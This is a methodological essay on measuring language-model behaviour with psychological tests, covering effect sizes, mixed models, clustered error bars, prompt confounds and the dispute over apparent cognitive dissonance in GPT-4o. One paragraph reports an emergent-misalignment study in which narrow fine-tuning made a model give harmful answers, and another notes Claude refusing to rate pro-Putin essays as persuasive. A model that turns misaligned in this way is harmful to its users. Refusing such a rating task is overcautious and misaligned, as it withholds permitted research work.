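Psychologists often report an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In an ordinary experiment on people, this standard deviation mostly reflects differences between people, with some measurement error, so d measures a treatment's effect relative to how much people normally vary.

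With repeated runs of one prompt, the denominator of d contains only sampling noise. Suppose a change of framing moves a model's average rating by 0.3 points. If the runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, d is 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, which would be very large in social psychology. If they have a standard deviation of 0.6, the same shift gives a d of 0.5. Changing the temperature can often move d from one of these values towards the other, and at temperature 0 the standard deviation is zero, so d has no finite value. Pooling several wordings before computing the standard deviation also changes d.

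Large values of this kind appear in the literature. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) told models that they were the most creative person on the planet and measured how far originality rose above each model's own average. The effect was d = 2.11 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.48 for Llama 3.3 70B. These values don't show whether Gemma's originality rose much more than Llama's or its scores varied less to begin with.

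*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* warns that low variance can inflate effect sizes and statistical power, and advises giving more weight to whether a pattern holds when the prompt and settings change than to its size or p-value. Reporting differences in the units of the scale also helps. Bao and Srikumar compared models with people by how often each chose the scenario that the psychological literature predicts would feel longer. In one example, which compared an evening with nothing to do with a busy one, the shares were 0.70 for people and 0.84 for models. Averaged across the illusions, the share was 0.17 higher for models. Temperature can affect proportions too, but a difference of 0.17 means the same for people and models.

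Żatuchin replaces d with Cliff's δ, the probability that a random answer from one condition exceeds a random answer from the other, minus the probability of the reverse. Cliff's δ suits skewed counts better, but it doesn't solve this problem because it measures how far two distributions overlap, and less sampling noise means less overlap. At temperature 0, any difference between two prompts, however small, gives a δ of 1 or −1.

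### A model with crossed effects

When every item appears in every wording, statisticians call the two factors crossed. A mixed model, which combines fixed and random effects, can handle both at once. For item i, wording j and run r, let x be 0 in the control condition and 1 in the treatment condition. Then

Yᵢⱼᵣ = μ + βx + (aᵢ + bᵢx) + (cⱼ + dⱼx) + eᵢⱼᵣ

Here μ is the average score in the control condition and β is the average effect. The term aᵢ is item i's tendency to draw high or low scores, and bᵢ is how much the effect on that item departs from β. The terms cⱼ and dⱼ do the same for wordings, and e is the noise between runs. In the R package lme4, which many psychologists use, this is

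score ~ condition + (1 + condition | item) + (1 + condition | wording)

The workflow paper gives a simpler version with only random intercepts (terms like a) for items and for sessions (separately started conversations), and no term for wordings. It advises adding random slopes (terms like b) where the condition varies within items or sessions. With a single model the condition nearly always varies this way, since the same item can go through both conditions. Leaving out b and d then assumes that the effect is identical in every item and wording, and if it isn't, the standard error of β comes out too small. Duan and colleagues used the session term for long conversations and dropped it for single trials. Paraphrases of a particular item belong to that item alone, so the formula has to treat them as nested in it.

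Simple designs don't need a multilevel model. With one item, 20 wordings and equal numbers of runs, the researcher can subtract the mean of the control runs from the mean of the treatment runs for each wording, then run an ordinary t-test on the 20 differences. This also makes it clear that n is 20, the number of wordings, rather than the number of runs. The workflow paper notes that analyzing such summaries is mathematically equivalent to the multilevel analysis when clusters are the same size.

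Neither approach works well with only a few clusters. The workflow paper warns that problems usually arise with fewer than about 20, though the exact number depends on the data, and it treats comparisons of fewer than five models as essentially descriptive. A researcher with three wordings is usually better off reporting all three results.

### More runs, more wordings or more items?

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational testing around 1972, uses these variances to plan studies. A first study estimates how much variation comes from each source. A second calculation, the decision study or D-study, predicts the precision of designs that haven't been run. In schools the sources might be exam questions, examiners and occasions, and examiners are expensive. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*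 (2026) applies the method to language models, where sampling any source takes model calls, so a researcher can divide one budget of calls among them.

For the average score of one model over nᵢ items, n_w wordings and nᵣ runs of each combination, the variance is

σ²ᵢ / nᵢ + σ²_w / n_w + σ²ᵢ_w / (nᵢn_w) + σ²ₑ / (nᵢn_wnᵣ)

where σ²ᵢ_w covers wordings that matter more for some items than for others. Suppose a pilot gives variances of 0.20 for items, 0.05 for wordings, 0.10 for their interaction and 0.40 for runs (invented figures), and the budget allows 1,000 calls:

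| Items | Wordings | Runs of each combination | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 5 | 4 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 20 | 1 | 0.08 |

The design with a single run per combination is the most precise, even though noise between runs is the largest of the four variances. All three designs make 1,000 calls, so the last term is 0.0004 in each. Moving calls from runs to items or wordings leaves that term unchanged and shrinks the other terms. But good items and wordings take human effort to write and check, while an extra run takes none, so researchers often choose a design between these extremes.

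There are other reasons to repeat runs. Anand used three runs per combination, noting that with only one, noise can't be separated from the interaction. In Żatuchin's simulations of a comparison between two prompts, five runs of each gave a less than 20% chance of detecting even a large difference, and it took 15 to 25 runs to reach 80%. Haase and colleagues suggest at least 50 runs for anyone interested in a model's exceptional answers as well as its average.

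Haase and colleagues measured such shares on the Alternate Uses Task, a creativity test in which people list uses for an everyday object, in this case a plastic bottle. They ran each of 10 prompts 100 times on each of 12 models. A program scored the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and fluency was the number of ideas in a response.

| Source of variation | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
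| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model–prompt interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Runs of the same prompt on the same model | 10.6% | 33.7% |

(Haase and colleagues don't report the interaction for fluency, so 10.8% is the remainder after subtracting the other shares.) A study of one model can't observe the variation in the first row. Within a single model, prompts and their interaction with the model account on average for about 82% of the remaining variation in originality and about 31% in fluency. By the design effect formula, 1,000 responses to 10 prompts would be worth about 12 independent answers for originality and 32 for fluency.

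Researchers shouldn't copy these shares into the plan for another study. Five of the ten prompts were deliberate strategies, such as giving an example or assigning a creative persona, and only four were small changes of phrasing, format, order or spelling. Average originality was about the same with the small changes as with the basic prompt, so most of the 36.4% reflects how well the strategies worked rather than how unstable the test is. The data also cover only one object. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also treated its three families of prompts as a sample of common strategies, but used different material and found that prompts contributed little compared with other sources. *Hidden Measurement Error* recommends a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in actual use, and warns that even then the resulting advice depends on which prompts the pilot included.

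The first row matters when a paper's title refers to "language models". The variance then includes another term, σ²_model / n_model, and n_model is 1 when only one model is tested. Increasing the other sample sizes does not reduce this term.

If a second model grades the responses, the grader is one more source of error. Anand studied this with 350,000 gradings of 42 systems on three public benchmarks, plus a larger panel on a fourth set of items. Graders have favourites, in the sense that one rates a given system higher than another grader would, and adding test items doesn't average this out when there is only one grader. Reliability therefore approaches a ceiling:

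σ²_system / (σ²_system + σ²_system×grader)

On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, Anand put the ceiling at 0.60 with a mixed panel of nine graders and 0.80 with the six current ones. The ceiling rose to 0.99 when graders chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one from 0 to 5, though a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second.

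### Error bars on model evaluations

Until recently most developers reported test scores for their models without any margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought standard methods from other fields to this problem, among them the clustered standard error. Economists and survey researchers had used it for decades. For n scores sᵢ with mean s̄, in clusters c, it is the square root of

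(1/n²) × Σ_c Σᵢ,ⱼ∈c (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The ordinary formula keeps only the products in which i and j are the same score. The clustered formula adds the products for pairs of scores in the same cluster, such as scores on two questions about one passage. If scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller found that the clustered standard error could be more than three times the ordinary one, a design effect above nine. Miller also recommended comparing two models question by question, for the same reason that conditions should share their wordings.

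How much the choice matters is visible in Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The study concerns a strange effect of training: a model that developers train further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf trained copies of an open model in this way, asked each of them eight questions 50 times, and had another model judge the 400 answers. In one copy, 5.25% were misaligned. Treating the 400 answers as independent would give a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 7%, and the conclusion that the training had clearly had an effect. Nadaf took the question as the unit and reported an interval from 0% to 15%. (Eight clusters are few even for that method.)

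The choice of unit can change the estimate as well as its margin of error. Another experiment in the paper put 83 questions to models trained on bad advice. In each of three training runs, it sampled the eight main questions 50 times each and the other 75 four times each, for 2,100 answers. The misaligned share was 27.7% averaged over questions and 23.0% averaged over answers. The eight main questions made up less than 10% of the questions but produced 57% of the answers, and the two averages imply that about 19% of those answers were misaligned, compared with about 29% for the other questions. Both averages are valid, but only the average over questions gives every question the same weight. Its interval runs from 21.3% to 34.6%, and further sampling of the same 83 questions would not narrow it much.

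Later work has extended Miller's method. Anand added the grader, which Miller's formulas don't cover. Żatuchin cites a report from NIST, the US standards agency, that recommends mixed models suited to counts and yes-or-no answers, and simulations to plan the sample size. *evalci* (2026) is a software library that computes paired and clustered comparisons from a table of items. Its stated rationale is that the statistics already existed but evaluators lacked a convenient, tested implementation. Evaluators are adopting these methods slowly. In an audit of 628 papers, Anand found that fewer than a quarter stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once.

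## Where do confounds come from when the subject is always the same?

A confound is a difference between two conditions other than the one the researcher meant to vary, and better error bars don't remove it. In research on people, a confound can come from the groups, if the patients who took the new drug were younger, or from the materials, if the leaflet about survival was also longer. When one model version produces every response and a script shuffles the order of the calls, confounds can come only from the materials.

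Suppose a prompt has a feature f that the researcher wants to study, such as survival framing, and another feature g, such as a cheerful tone. Each is 1 when present and 0 when absent. If the treatment prompt has both and the control prompt has neither, the experiment measures

E[Y | f=1, g=1] − E[Y | f=0, g=0]

which equals

(E[Y | f=1, g=1] − E[Y | f=0, g=1]) + (E[Y | f=0, g=1] − E[Y | f=0, g=0])

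The left-hand bracket is the effect of the framing, and the right-hand bracket is the effect of the tone. More runs make the total more precise, but they can't divide it between the two. The researcher knows the effect of replacing one whole prompt with the other, but not whether to call it an effect of framing, tone, or both.

Almost any feature of a prompt can be g. Tone can matter even in the instructions. Oh and Demberg, whom Lin cites, got different judgments on moral dilemmas when they changed "Respond with one word only" to "Can you respond with one word only?" In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (2026), both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 gave higher ratings of guilt when the incriminating evidence came last, although the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2. A researcher who compares forensic evidence with eyewitness testimony, and always puts the forensic evidence last, is therefore partly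 measuring the effect of position. Giving a model the same inventory in English and Korean to look for cultural differences also introduces the translator's word choices and may change how well the model follows instructions.

The hardest confounds to notice come from what a prompt implies, because they don't appear in the text. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (2026) compared models' answers to recognisable and unrecognisable versions of health questionnaires. OpenAI's o1 models scored in the hazardous range on a drinking questionnaire, but lower when they could recognise it. GPT-4o models' drinking scores changed little or rose, while their mental health scores changed a lot. Because the distortion varies by model and topic, a researcher can't measure it once and apply the same correction everywhere.

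### The price tag and the rest of the shop

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found an implied confound in simulated market research. They wanted to know how demand for a product depends on its price when everything else stays constant. They set 11 prices for each of 40 supermarket products, from zero to twice the regular price. At each price, they told GPT-4o mini that it was a customer and asked 50 times whether it would buy. They also surveyed 1,000 people about the same products.

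People bought less as the price rose, but the model's demand curve was an inverted U, with purchases first becoming more common as the price rose and then less common. The curve kept this shape when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero.

To see what else changed with the price, they had the model fill in blanks in a description of the same shopping trip. When the stated price was higher, the model also filled in a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product, and more days until the product expired. A low price therefore went with a shop where rival products were also cheap and the food was closer to its expiry date, so it didn't amount to a bargain. These things go together in real sales, and a model trained on records of the real world reproduces the association.

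Gui and Toubia describe the problem using computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation. P(Y | do(D)) is the probability of a purchase Y when someone sets the price to D. P(Y | D) is the probability of a purchase when the price happens to be D, along with whatever usually accompanies that price. A prompt that only mentions a price can be read as a request for either probability, and the two differ. A better model won't solve this, because a single response can't be right for both.

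Stating in the prompt what should stay constant only partly solved the problem. Demographic details about the customer improved the curve without fully correcting it. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of Coca-Cola's rival, the curve became a step, with simulated customers buying whenever Coke cost no more than the rival and never otherwise. Real shoppers often ignore the rival's price, but it was one of the few facts in the prompt. In another test, Gui and Toubia expanded each customer's description in stages from 14 characteristics to 30, and the errors shrank at first and then grew.

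Their remedy is to tell the model in the prompt how the experiment works: the price is drawn at random from a stated range, and the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation. Predictions improved for every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the probability of purchase fell from 0.532 to 0.397. Both figures are poor, since always answering 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5.

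This comparison is also confounded, because the revised prompt changes the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customer behaviour. Some of the improvement may come from the new role and not from the information about randomisation.

The remedy also gives up blinding, which means hiding an experiment's design from its participants. Psychologists blind people because those who know the design may behave as they think the researcher wants, and because a decision made with knowledge of the experiment is unlike an everyday one. Gui and Toubia think that simulations of people can do without blinding. Losing it is a bigger problem when the model itself is the object of study. The revised prompt asks the model to forecast someone else's choice, which is different from measuring the model's own choice. If the prompt about surgery explained that other runs would get the mortality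 figures, both framings would be in the context window, and the experiment would no longer test the effect of seeing only one.

### Essays for and against Putin

Gui and Toubia could tell that something was wrong because they had real shoppers as a benchmark. Claims about the model itself have no such benchmark, so a suspected confound is much harder to confirm or dismiss. A 2025 dispute in the journal PNAS is an example.

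Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people are supposed to feel when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs. In a standard experiment, people write an essay in favour of something they oppose, and their attitudes then move towards the position they argued for. This happens mainly when they believe they chose to write the essay, because someone who wrote it on a boss's orders can explain the essay by those orders.

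In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) adapted this procedure for GPT-4o. In their first study they held 150 conversations through the ChatGPT website, with memory turned off. GPT wrote an essay in favour of Vladimir Putin in fifty of them, an essay against him in another fifty, and a control essay about the normal distribution in the rest. For the Putin essays, the researchers told GPT that it could "freely choose" which side to argue, but that they already had essays on one side and needed more on the other.

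Lehr and colleagues then announced an unrelated task and asked GPT to rate Putin without relying on the essay. GPT rated his overall leadership, his impact on Russia, his economic policies and his vision on seven-point scales. Each question was asked in a separate branch of the conversation, so no rating could influence another. The combined score, in standard deviations, averaged 1.04 after a favourable essay, 0.00 after the control essay and −1.03 after a critical one. The difference between the favourable and critical conditions was d = 3.78, which is very large by human standards, though with a single model the denominator of d contains only the noise between runs.

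They recognised that this result didn't require anything like dissonance. A model continues the text in its context window, and a page of praise for Putin may make more praise likely. They called this a "context window effect" and reasoned that it shouldn't depend on whether GPT had a choice. So in their second study, they used the earlier prompts in half the conversations and ordered GPT to write a particular essay in the other half. The study had six conditions with 150 conversations each, 900 in total.

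| Essay | Mean rating after an order | Mean rating after "free choice" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |

Relative to the control essays, the favourable essays had an effect of d = 2.01 when GPT was ordered to write them and 2.75 when it was given a choice. For the critical essays, the values were 1.37 and 1.83. Choice widened the gap between the two kinds of essay by 0.56 standard deviations, or about a third. On the original scale, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, GPT rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after a freely chosen favourable essay than after a freely chosen critical one, and his impact on Russia two points higher.

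Lehr and colleagues tried to control for two possible confounds. GPT seemed to rate Putin lower in some accounts than in others on the same day, so they collected conversations in sets of six, one per condition, within one account and one day. They also considered that GPT might write better essays when it had a choice, so they had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays on the author's apparent view of Putin's leadership, positivity, clarity, and how satisfying a like-minded reader would find them. The essays differed slightly between the choice conditions, but adjusting for the four ratings only reduced the choice effect from 0.56 to 0.53.

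In the published abstract, Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o shows "a functional analog of humanlike selfhood", but leave open how closely the mechanism resembles the human one. They deny that the results show consciousness or free will.

### The objection and the reply

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, argue that the context window can't be a rival hypothesis because it is just part of how the model works. Every influence of a prompt passes through the context window, including any influence of the words "freely choose". They add that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can dramatically change a model's output, and that Lehr and colleagues have no evidence that the choice effect is anything more than this.

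Cummins and colleagues also reran the first study on the chat website, through the API (the interface that programs use), and with the whole exchange as a single block of text with labels for each author. In each version, either GPT-4o wrote the essay, as before, or the user's message contained it. The ratings followed the direction of the essay in both cases. They conclude that the model is sensitive to context in general, and that the ratings don't reflect a conflict with its own past behaviour.

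In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reject the charge of anthropomorphism, saying they had clearly stated that GPT-4o only mimics human dissonance. They also offer new data that they say invalidate the letter's evidence, but the summary of the reply doesn't describe the data. The data would restore a role for authorship only if they showed that an essay moves the ratings more when the model wrote it than when a user supplied the same text.

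### What is left after the essay's direction

Cummins and colleagues have the better argument about the basic shift in ratings. If a supplied essay also moves the ratings, the shift can occur without the model writing anything. Lehr and colleagues had already partly conceded this. In their second study, essays the model was ordered to write still produced a gap of 1.76, about three quarters of the gap under choice, whereas people who write under orders usually change their attitudes little. They suggested that context might explain the gap under orders.

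But Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first study, in which every prompt offered a choice, so their experiment provides no evidence about the extra 0.56.

Something in the choice prompts made the essay's direction affect GPT's ratings of Putin more strongly. If only direction mattered, orders and choices should have led to the same ratings, because both produced essays in the same directions. Essay quality is an unlikely explanation, since Claude rated the critical essays slightly milder under choice (1.14 against 1.04, where 1 is "very negative"), yet GPT rated Putin lower after them than after the ordered ones. If the choice prompts had simply made GPT's ratings more generous, the ratings would have risen after both kinds of essay instead of moving apart.

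Choice may not have caused the difference between conditions, because the prompts also differ in tone, justification and repetition. The choice prompt gives a reason for the request, mentions both sides, and ends by asking for an essay that presents Putin as either a good or a bad leader. The order for a favourable essay gives no such reason, names the required direction three times, and ends with "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." Each condition had only one wording, so its 150 conversations are repeated samples of a single prompt and can't separate the effect of choice from the effects of the other differences.

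In one of the 12 small pilots in the study's supporting material, Lehr and colleagues tested two versions of the condition without choice. Choice widened the gap by 0.91 compared with an order, but by only 0.52 compared with a statement that GPT had been randomly assigned to one side. Lehr and colleagues find this unsurprising, since an order makes the lack of choice more obvious. But part of the larger figure may instead have come from the harshness of the order. With about 20 conversations per condition, the difference between the two figures could also be noise.

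One branch of the same pilot is harder to explain by perceived choice. After the essay, Lehr and colleagues asked GPT whether it had freely chosen what to write, and in the choice condition it often answered that it hadn't. They expected such a denial to work against any drive towards consistency. But the means they report imply that choice widened the gap by 0.94 relative to an order, about as much as when GPT wasn't asked the question. GPT's statements about its own choice may not reflect whatever produced its ratings, but the wording of the choice prompt seems to have had its effect whether or not GPT later described the essay as freely chosen.

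Other pilots make it unlikely that the choice effect came from the wording of one sentence. It appeared with several versions of the prompts and in essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi. It wasn't very stable, though. Two of the first four pilots were inconclusive, and a later one on Putin's leadership style showed no clear choice effect. In another pair of pilots, the effect was 0.26 without the instruction to disregard the essay and 0.87 with it. Lehr and colleagues think the instruction removed a tendency to please the user, which they suspected was stronger after an order. They may be right, but only if orders and choices imply different things about what the user thinks of Putin, which would be another confound.

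Choice could also affect a model's answers even if the model has no self. People who read a stranger's essay praising Putin will expect the stranger to like Putin more if the essay was written freely than if it was written under orders. Human writing often links what people choose to what they believe, and a model could reproduce this pattern when it continues a conversation in which one speaker has freely taken a side. Lehr and colleagues might accept this as a form of the mimicry they describe, but the pattern applies to people in general, so it should also appear when someone else wrote the essay.

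An experiment could test that by varying the direction of the essay, the freedom to choose and the authorship together. In half the conversations the model would write the essay, and in the other half the user would supply an equivalent essay and explain that a colleague had written it freely or under orders. The model would then rate Putin in every conversation. Let G be the average rating after favourable essays minus the average after critical ones. The quantity of interest is

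[G(own, free) − G(own, ordered)] − [G(colleague's, free) − G(colleague's, ordered)]

This should be clearly above zero if choice matters only because the model's output depends on what it has itself done, and near zero if "freely" simply gives any essay more weight. A result above zero would show that authorship affects the ratings in a way that Cummins and colleagues' account doesn't predict. It wouldn't prove that the model has a self, because chat software marks each turn as the user's or the model's, and developers train models to treat the two differently.

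### Controls for prompts

The simplest control is to write several wordings for each condition. Accidental features, such as an unusual word in only one prompt, then tend to average out because they differ between wordings. Features shared by all the wordings of one condition remain. Twenty harsh orders and twenty polite invitations still differ in tone, so a test with all forty would very precisely measure a difference that tone might explain. People who don't know the hypothesis can help by rating the prompts for tone, length and clarity before any model is tested.

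Researchers can separate a shared feature from the one of interest by crossing the two in a factorial design. The prompts in the Putin study paired free choice with a polite request, and no choice with insistence. A full design would add an order without insistence and a free choice with insistence, such as "I insist that you decide for yourself which side to argue." The table below shows the gap between favourable and critical essays. The values 1.76 and 2.32 come from the study, and the other two are invented.

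| | Insistent | Not insistent |
|---|---|---|
| No choice | 1.76 | 2.22 |
| Free choice | 1.86 | 2.32 |

With these figures, choice adds 0.10 and the absence of insistence adds 0.46. Swapping the two invented values also swaps these effects. The published results fit both tables equally well.

A researcher could treat the stated need for essays as a further factor. Including the direction of the essay, there would be 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Running ten wordings of each combination five times would take 800 conversations, fewer than Lehr and colleagues held.

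Crossing doesn't work when the treatment is added text, because added text always makes the prompt longer. Researchers can instead use a placebo, as in drug trials. The placebo text has the same length, tone and position as the treatment, but its content shouldn't affect the answer. In Anesti and colleagues' experiment, for example, the model's estimates of inflation rose sharply when the prompt included recent inflation figures. A third condition with a similar paragraph of rainfall figures would show how much of that rise came from having any extra numbers in the prompt.

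For the Putin study, a good placebo would be a free choice about something trivial. The prompt could fix the essay's direction and let GPT freely choose whether to use headings. If this also widened the gap, the language of choice would be having an effect even without a choice of position. The control essays in the original study partly address this, since their choice prompt also invited GPT to "freely choose" a type of essay about the normal distribution. They test whether the phrase itself changes ratings of Putin, but not whether it changes the influence of an essay about him. It's safer to use several placebo texts because none is certain to be inert, as the effect of Coca-Cola's rival price suggests.

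Language models also allow a control that would be impossible with people. Through an API, a researcher can write any part of the earlier conversation, including the model's own turns. The researcher can therefore present an essay that GPT wrote after an order, word for word, as its response to the choice prompt, and vice versa. If the choice effect remained after this swap, differences between the essays couldn't be the cause. This is a stronger check than adjusting for Claude's ratings, which can correct only for the qualities that Claude rated. Claude's average clarity rating was also about 6.9 out of 7 in every condition, which left little room to register differences. Lehr and colleagues wanted to ask how persuasive each essay was, but Claude consistently refused to rate favourable essays about Putin as persuasive, so they asked how satisfied a like-minded reader would be.

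Finally, a manipulation check tests whether the treatment changed what it was meant to change. In research on people, researchers often ask a question at the end of the session. With a model, they should ask it in a separate branch of the conversation, so that neither the question nor the answer is in the context window when the model produces its ratings. The same method can detect unintended changes, as Gui and Toubia showed with their blanks for past prices and expiry dates. In the Putin study, one could ask what the person requesting the essay probably thinks of Putin. If the answers differed between orders and choices, that would reveal a possible confound, and the researcher could rewrite the prompts before the main experiment. Matching answers would be weaker evidence against a confound, because a cue can affect a model's ratings without affecting its answer to a question about that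 cue.

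## Does the same test give the same model the same score twice?

Even when matched prompts make a comparison between conditions fair, the scores may be unstable. Psychologists check stability by giving people the same test again (test–retest reliability) or an equivalent version with different wording (parallel-forms reliability). Lin puts the usual benchmark for established human tests at 0.70 to 0.90. One well-validated questionnaire on the Big Five (the five broad traits of mainstream personality research) has a test–retest reliability of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks.

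These figures are correlations across people. They are high when the people who scored highest the first time also score highest the second time. A single model gives only one pair of scores, which isn't enough to compute a correlation. Researchers therefore correlate answers across items, count how many answers stay the same, or measure how much the distribution of answers changes. A value of 0.80 on one of these measures doesn't mean the same thing as 0.80 for a human questionnaire.

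### Sending the identical prompt again

The item about worrying about the future, from the start of this report, had a scale from 1 to 5, with invented probabilities of 0.15, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05 for the answers 1 to 4 and almost none for 5. At temperature 1, the chance that two runs give the same answer is

0.15² + 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.05² = 0.365

At temperature 0 the chance is 1, but this is because the sampling rule always picks the most probable answer. A model that gave "2" a probability of 0.95 would also return a 2 every time, so the setting hides the difference between a model that nearly always answers 2 and one that does so half the time. Löhn and colleagues likewise note that deterministic settings can guarantee perfect test–retest reliability but cover only a small fragment of a model's behaviour. Lin adds that the most repeatable setting may be the least representative of ordinary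 use.

Averaging is another easy route to a repeatable score. At temperature 1, two averages of 100 runs each will usually lie within about 0.2 of each other on this item. As long as the weights stay fixed, a researcher can fix poor test–retest reliability by paying for more runs. (Over months, a hosted model may also change version.)

Recent models answer fairly consistently when a test is repeated. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven questionnaires to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, five times in English and five times in Chinese. Answers correlated highly between repetitions for most models. The choice of items may explain part of this correlation, since any polite model will give broadly similar answers to a battery that covers both fairness and sadistic impulses.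 But a model's answers on one repetition also resembled its answers on the others more than they resembled other models' answers, closely enough to identify the model.

An average can be repeatable even when answers are missing. After a fixed number of retries, 13.3% of the items had no valid answer. Kimi-K2 left 34.1% unanswered in English but 6.5% in Chinese, so its averages in the two languages are based on partly different items. Models also tended to score higher on loyalty and respect for authority in Chinese than in English, and lower on fairness and agreeableness. The two language versions often weren't equivalent forms of the test, though translators intend them to be.

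### "Case 1" or "(A)"

The best-known failure of equivalent forms involves dilemmas in which a model must choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes will spare, such as passengers or pedestrians, the old or the young. Takemoto used tens of thousands of these dilemmas to estimate the moral preferences of several models. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced the results for Llama 2 7B, a small open model, but found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed nearly all of the estimated preferences.

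A confound in the items partly explains this. Llama 2 leaned towards the first option with the original labels, but with the new ones it almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. A preference for one position should have shown up as no moral preference, but the program that generated the dilemmas hadn't balanced the options. In the dilemmas about age, choosing the first option saved the old 6,385 times and the young 2,071 times. A model that leaned towards the first option would therefore seem to favour the old, and one that always took the second would seem to favour the young.

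Oh and Demberg then balanced the items and tested more models. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model they tested with 16 prompt formulations, changed 19.8% of its answers when they switched the labels to letters. It gave the same answer under all 16 formulations for only 12.6% of the dilemmas.

Some of this instability is probably sampling noise, because the temperature was 0.6. Turning the instruction into a question changed 11.3% of the answers, and two unusual separators between parts of the prompt changed 10.9% and 11.4%. Such different edits are unlikely to have such similar effects unless rerunning the identical prompt also changes roughly a tenth of the answers. Oh and Demberg's comparison doesn't include that rerun, but if this guess is right, the new labels account for about half of the 19.8%.

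They conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. But their results also fit a narrower explanation, in which the model has a clear preference in some dilemmas and is close to indifferent in others, where a trivial cue can change the answer. Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent about saving more lives and about saving humans over pets. When one option killed people and the other killed nobody, accuracy was high across the prompt variations.

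### Rewording, reversing and repunctuating

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested whether 17 models gave the same answers to equivalent forms of questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They rephrased every item, reversed the order of the answer options, or ended the prompt with "Your answer?" instead of "Your answer:". Each model ran five times at its default temperature, with one item per prompt. The table gives the share of answers on the morality questionnaire that stayed the same for four of the models.

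| Model | Items rephrased | Options reversed | Punctuation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Jung and colleagues compared the models' consistency on rephrased items with that of 144 Americans who answered both versions. Most models were about as consistent as people, though the criterion was lenient, since a model failed only if it would have been an outlier among the participants. Reversing the answer options reduced consistency more. On the sexism questionnaire, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers when the options were reversed. Jung and colleagues call the overall reliability moderate.

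The last column helps to interpret the others. Qwen 2.5 72B changed 3% of its answers when only the punctuation changed, so sampling noise can't explain why it changed 53% when the options were reversed. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about a third of its answers whatever the edit was, so its answers may just vary between runs, with little sensitivity to wording or order. Running the original prompt twice and comparing the answers would settle this.

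The score can also stay the same when individual answers change. Suppose 12 of 30 answers each move by one point. If six go up and six go down, the average stays the same. If all 12 go up, the average rises by 0.4 points. Random changes tend to cancel out, whereas a bias towards the first option can push many answers in the same direction.

### Are current models steadier?

The most extreme figures on prompt format come from old models. Lin cites work in which trivial changes, such as extra spaces, moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

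Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, put equivalent versions of factual and opinion questions to models from four open families, using temperature 0 to remove sampling noise. For each question, they calculated the share of versions that produced the most common answer. This share averaged 0.94 for synonym swaps, 0.91 for paraphrased instructions, 0.81 for layout changes, and 0.80 for changed option labels. Answers to opinion questions were less stable than answers to factual ones, averaging 0.74 compared with 0.87 when the layout changed.

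Kamal and colleagues' figure for shuffled options is far lower, at 0.41, and even factual questions reached only 0.49. The 0.41 may be misleading, because they describe translating substituted labels back into the options they stood for but don't describe doing the same for shuffled options. If they compared only the letters, a model that chose the same answer every time would look inconsistent. Jung and colleagues' results are better evidence that option order matters.

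Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, avoided sampling altogether by reading the probability of each answer directly from 13 small open models. They used five versions each of the instruction, the item, the option symbols and the description of a persona. These combine into 5⁴ = 625 equivalent prompts for every item and persona. To compare two prompts, they measured how much probability has to move along the answer scale, and how far, to turn one set of answers into the other. This is the 1-Wasserstein distance:

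W = Σₖ |F(k) − G(k)|

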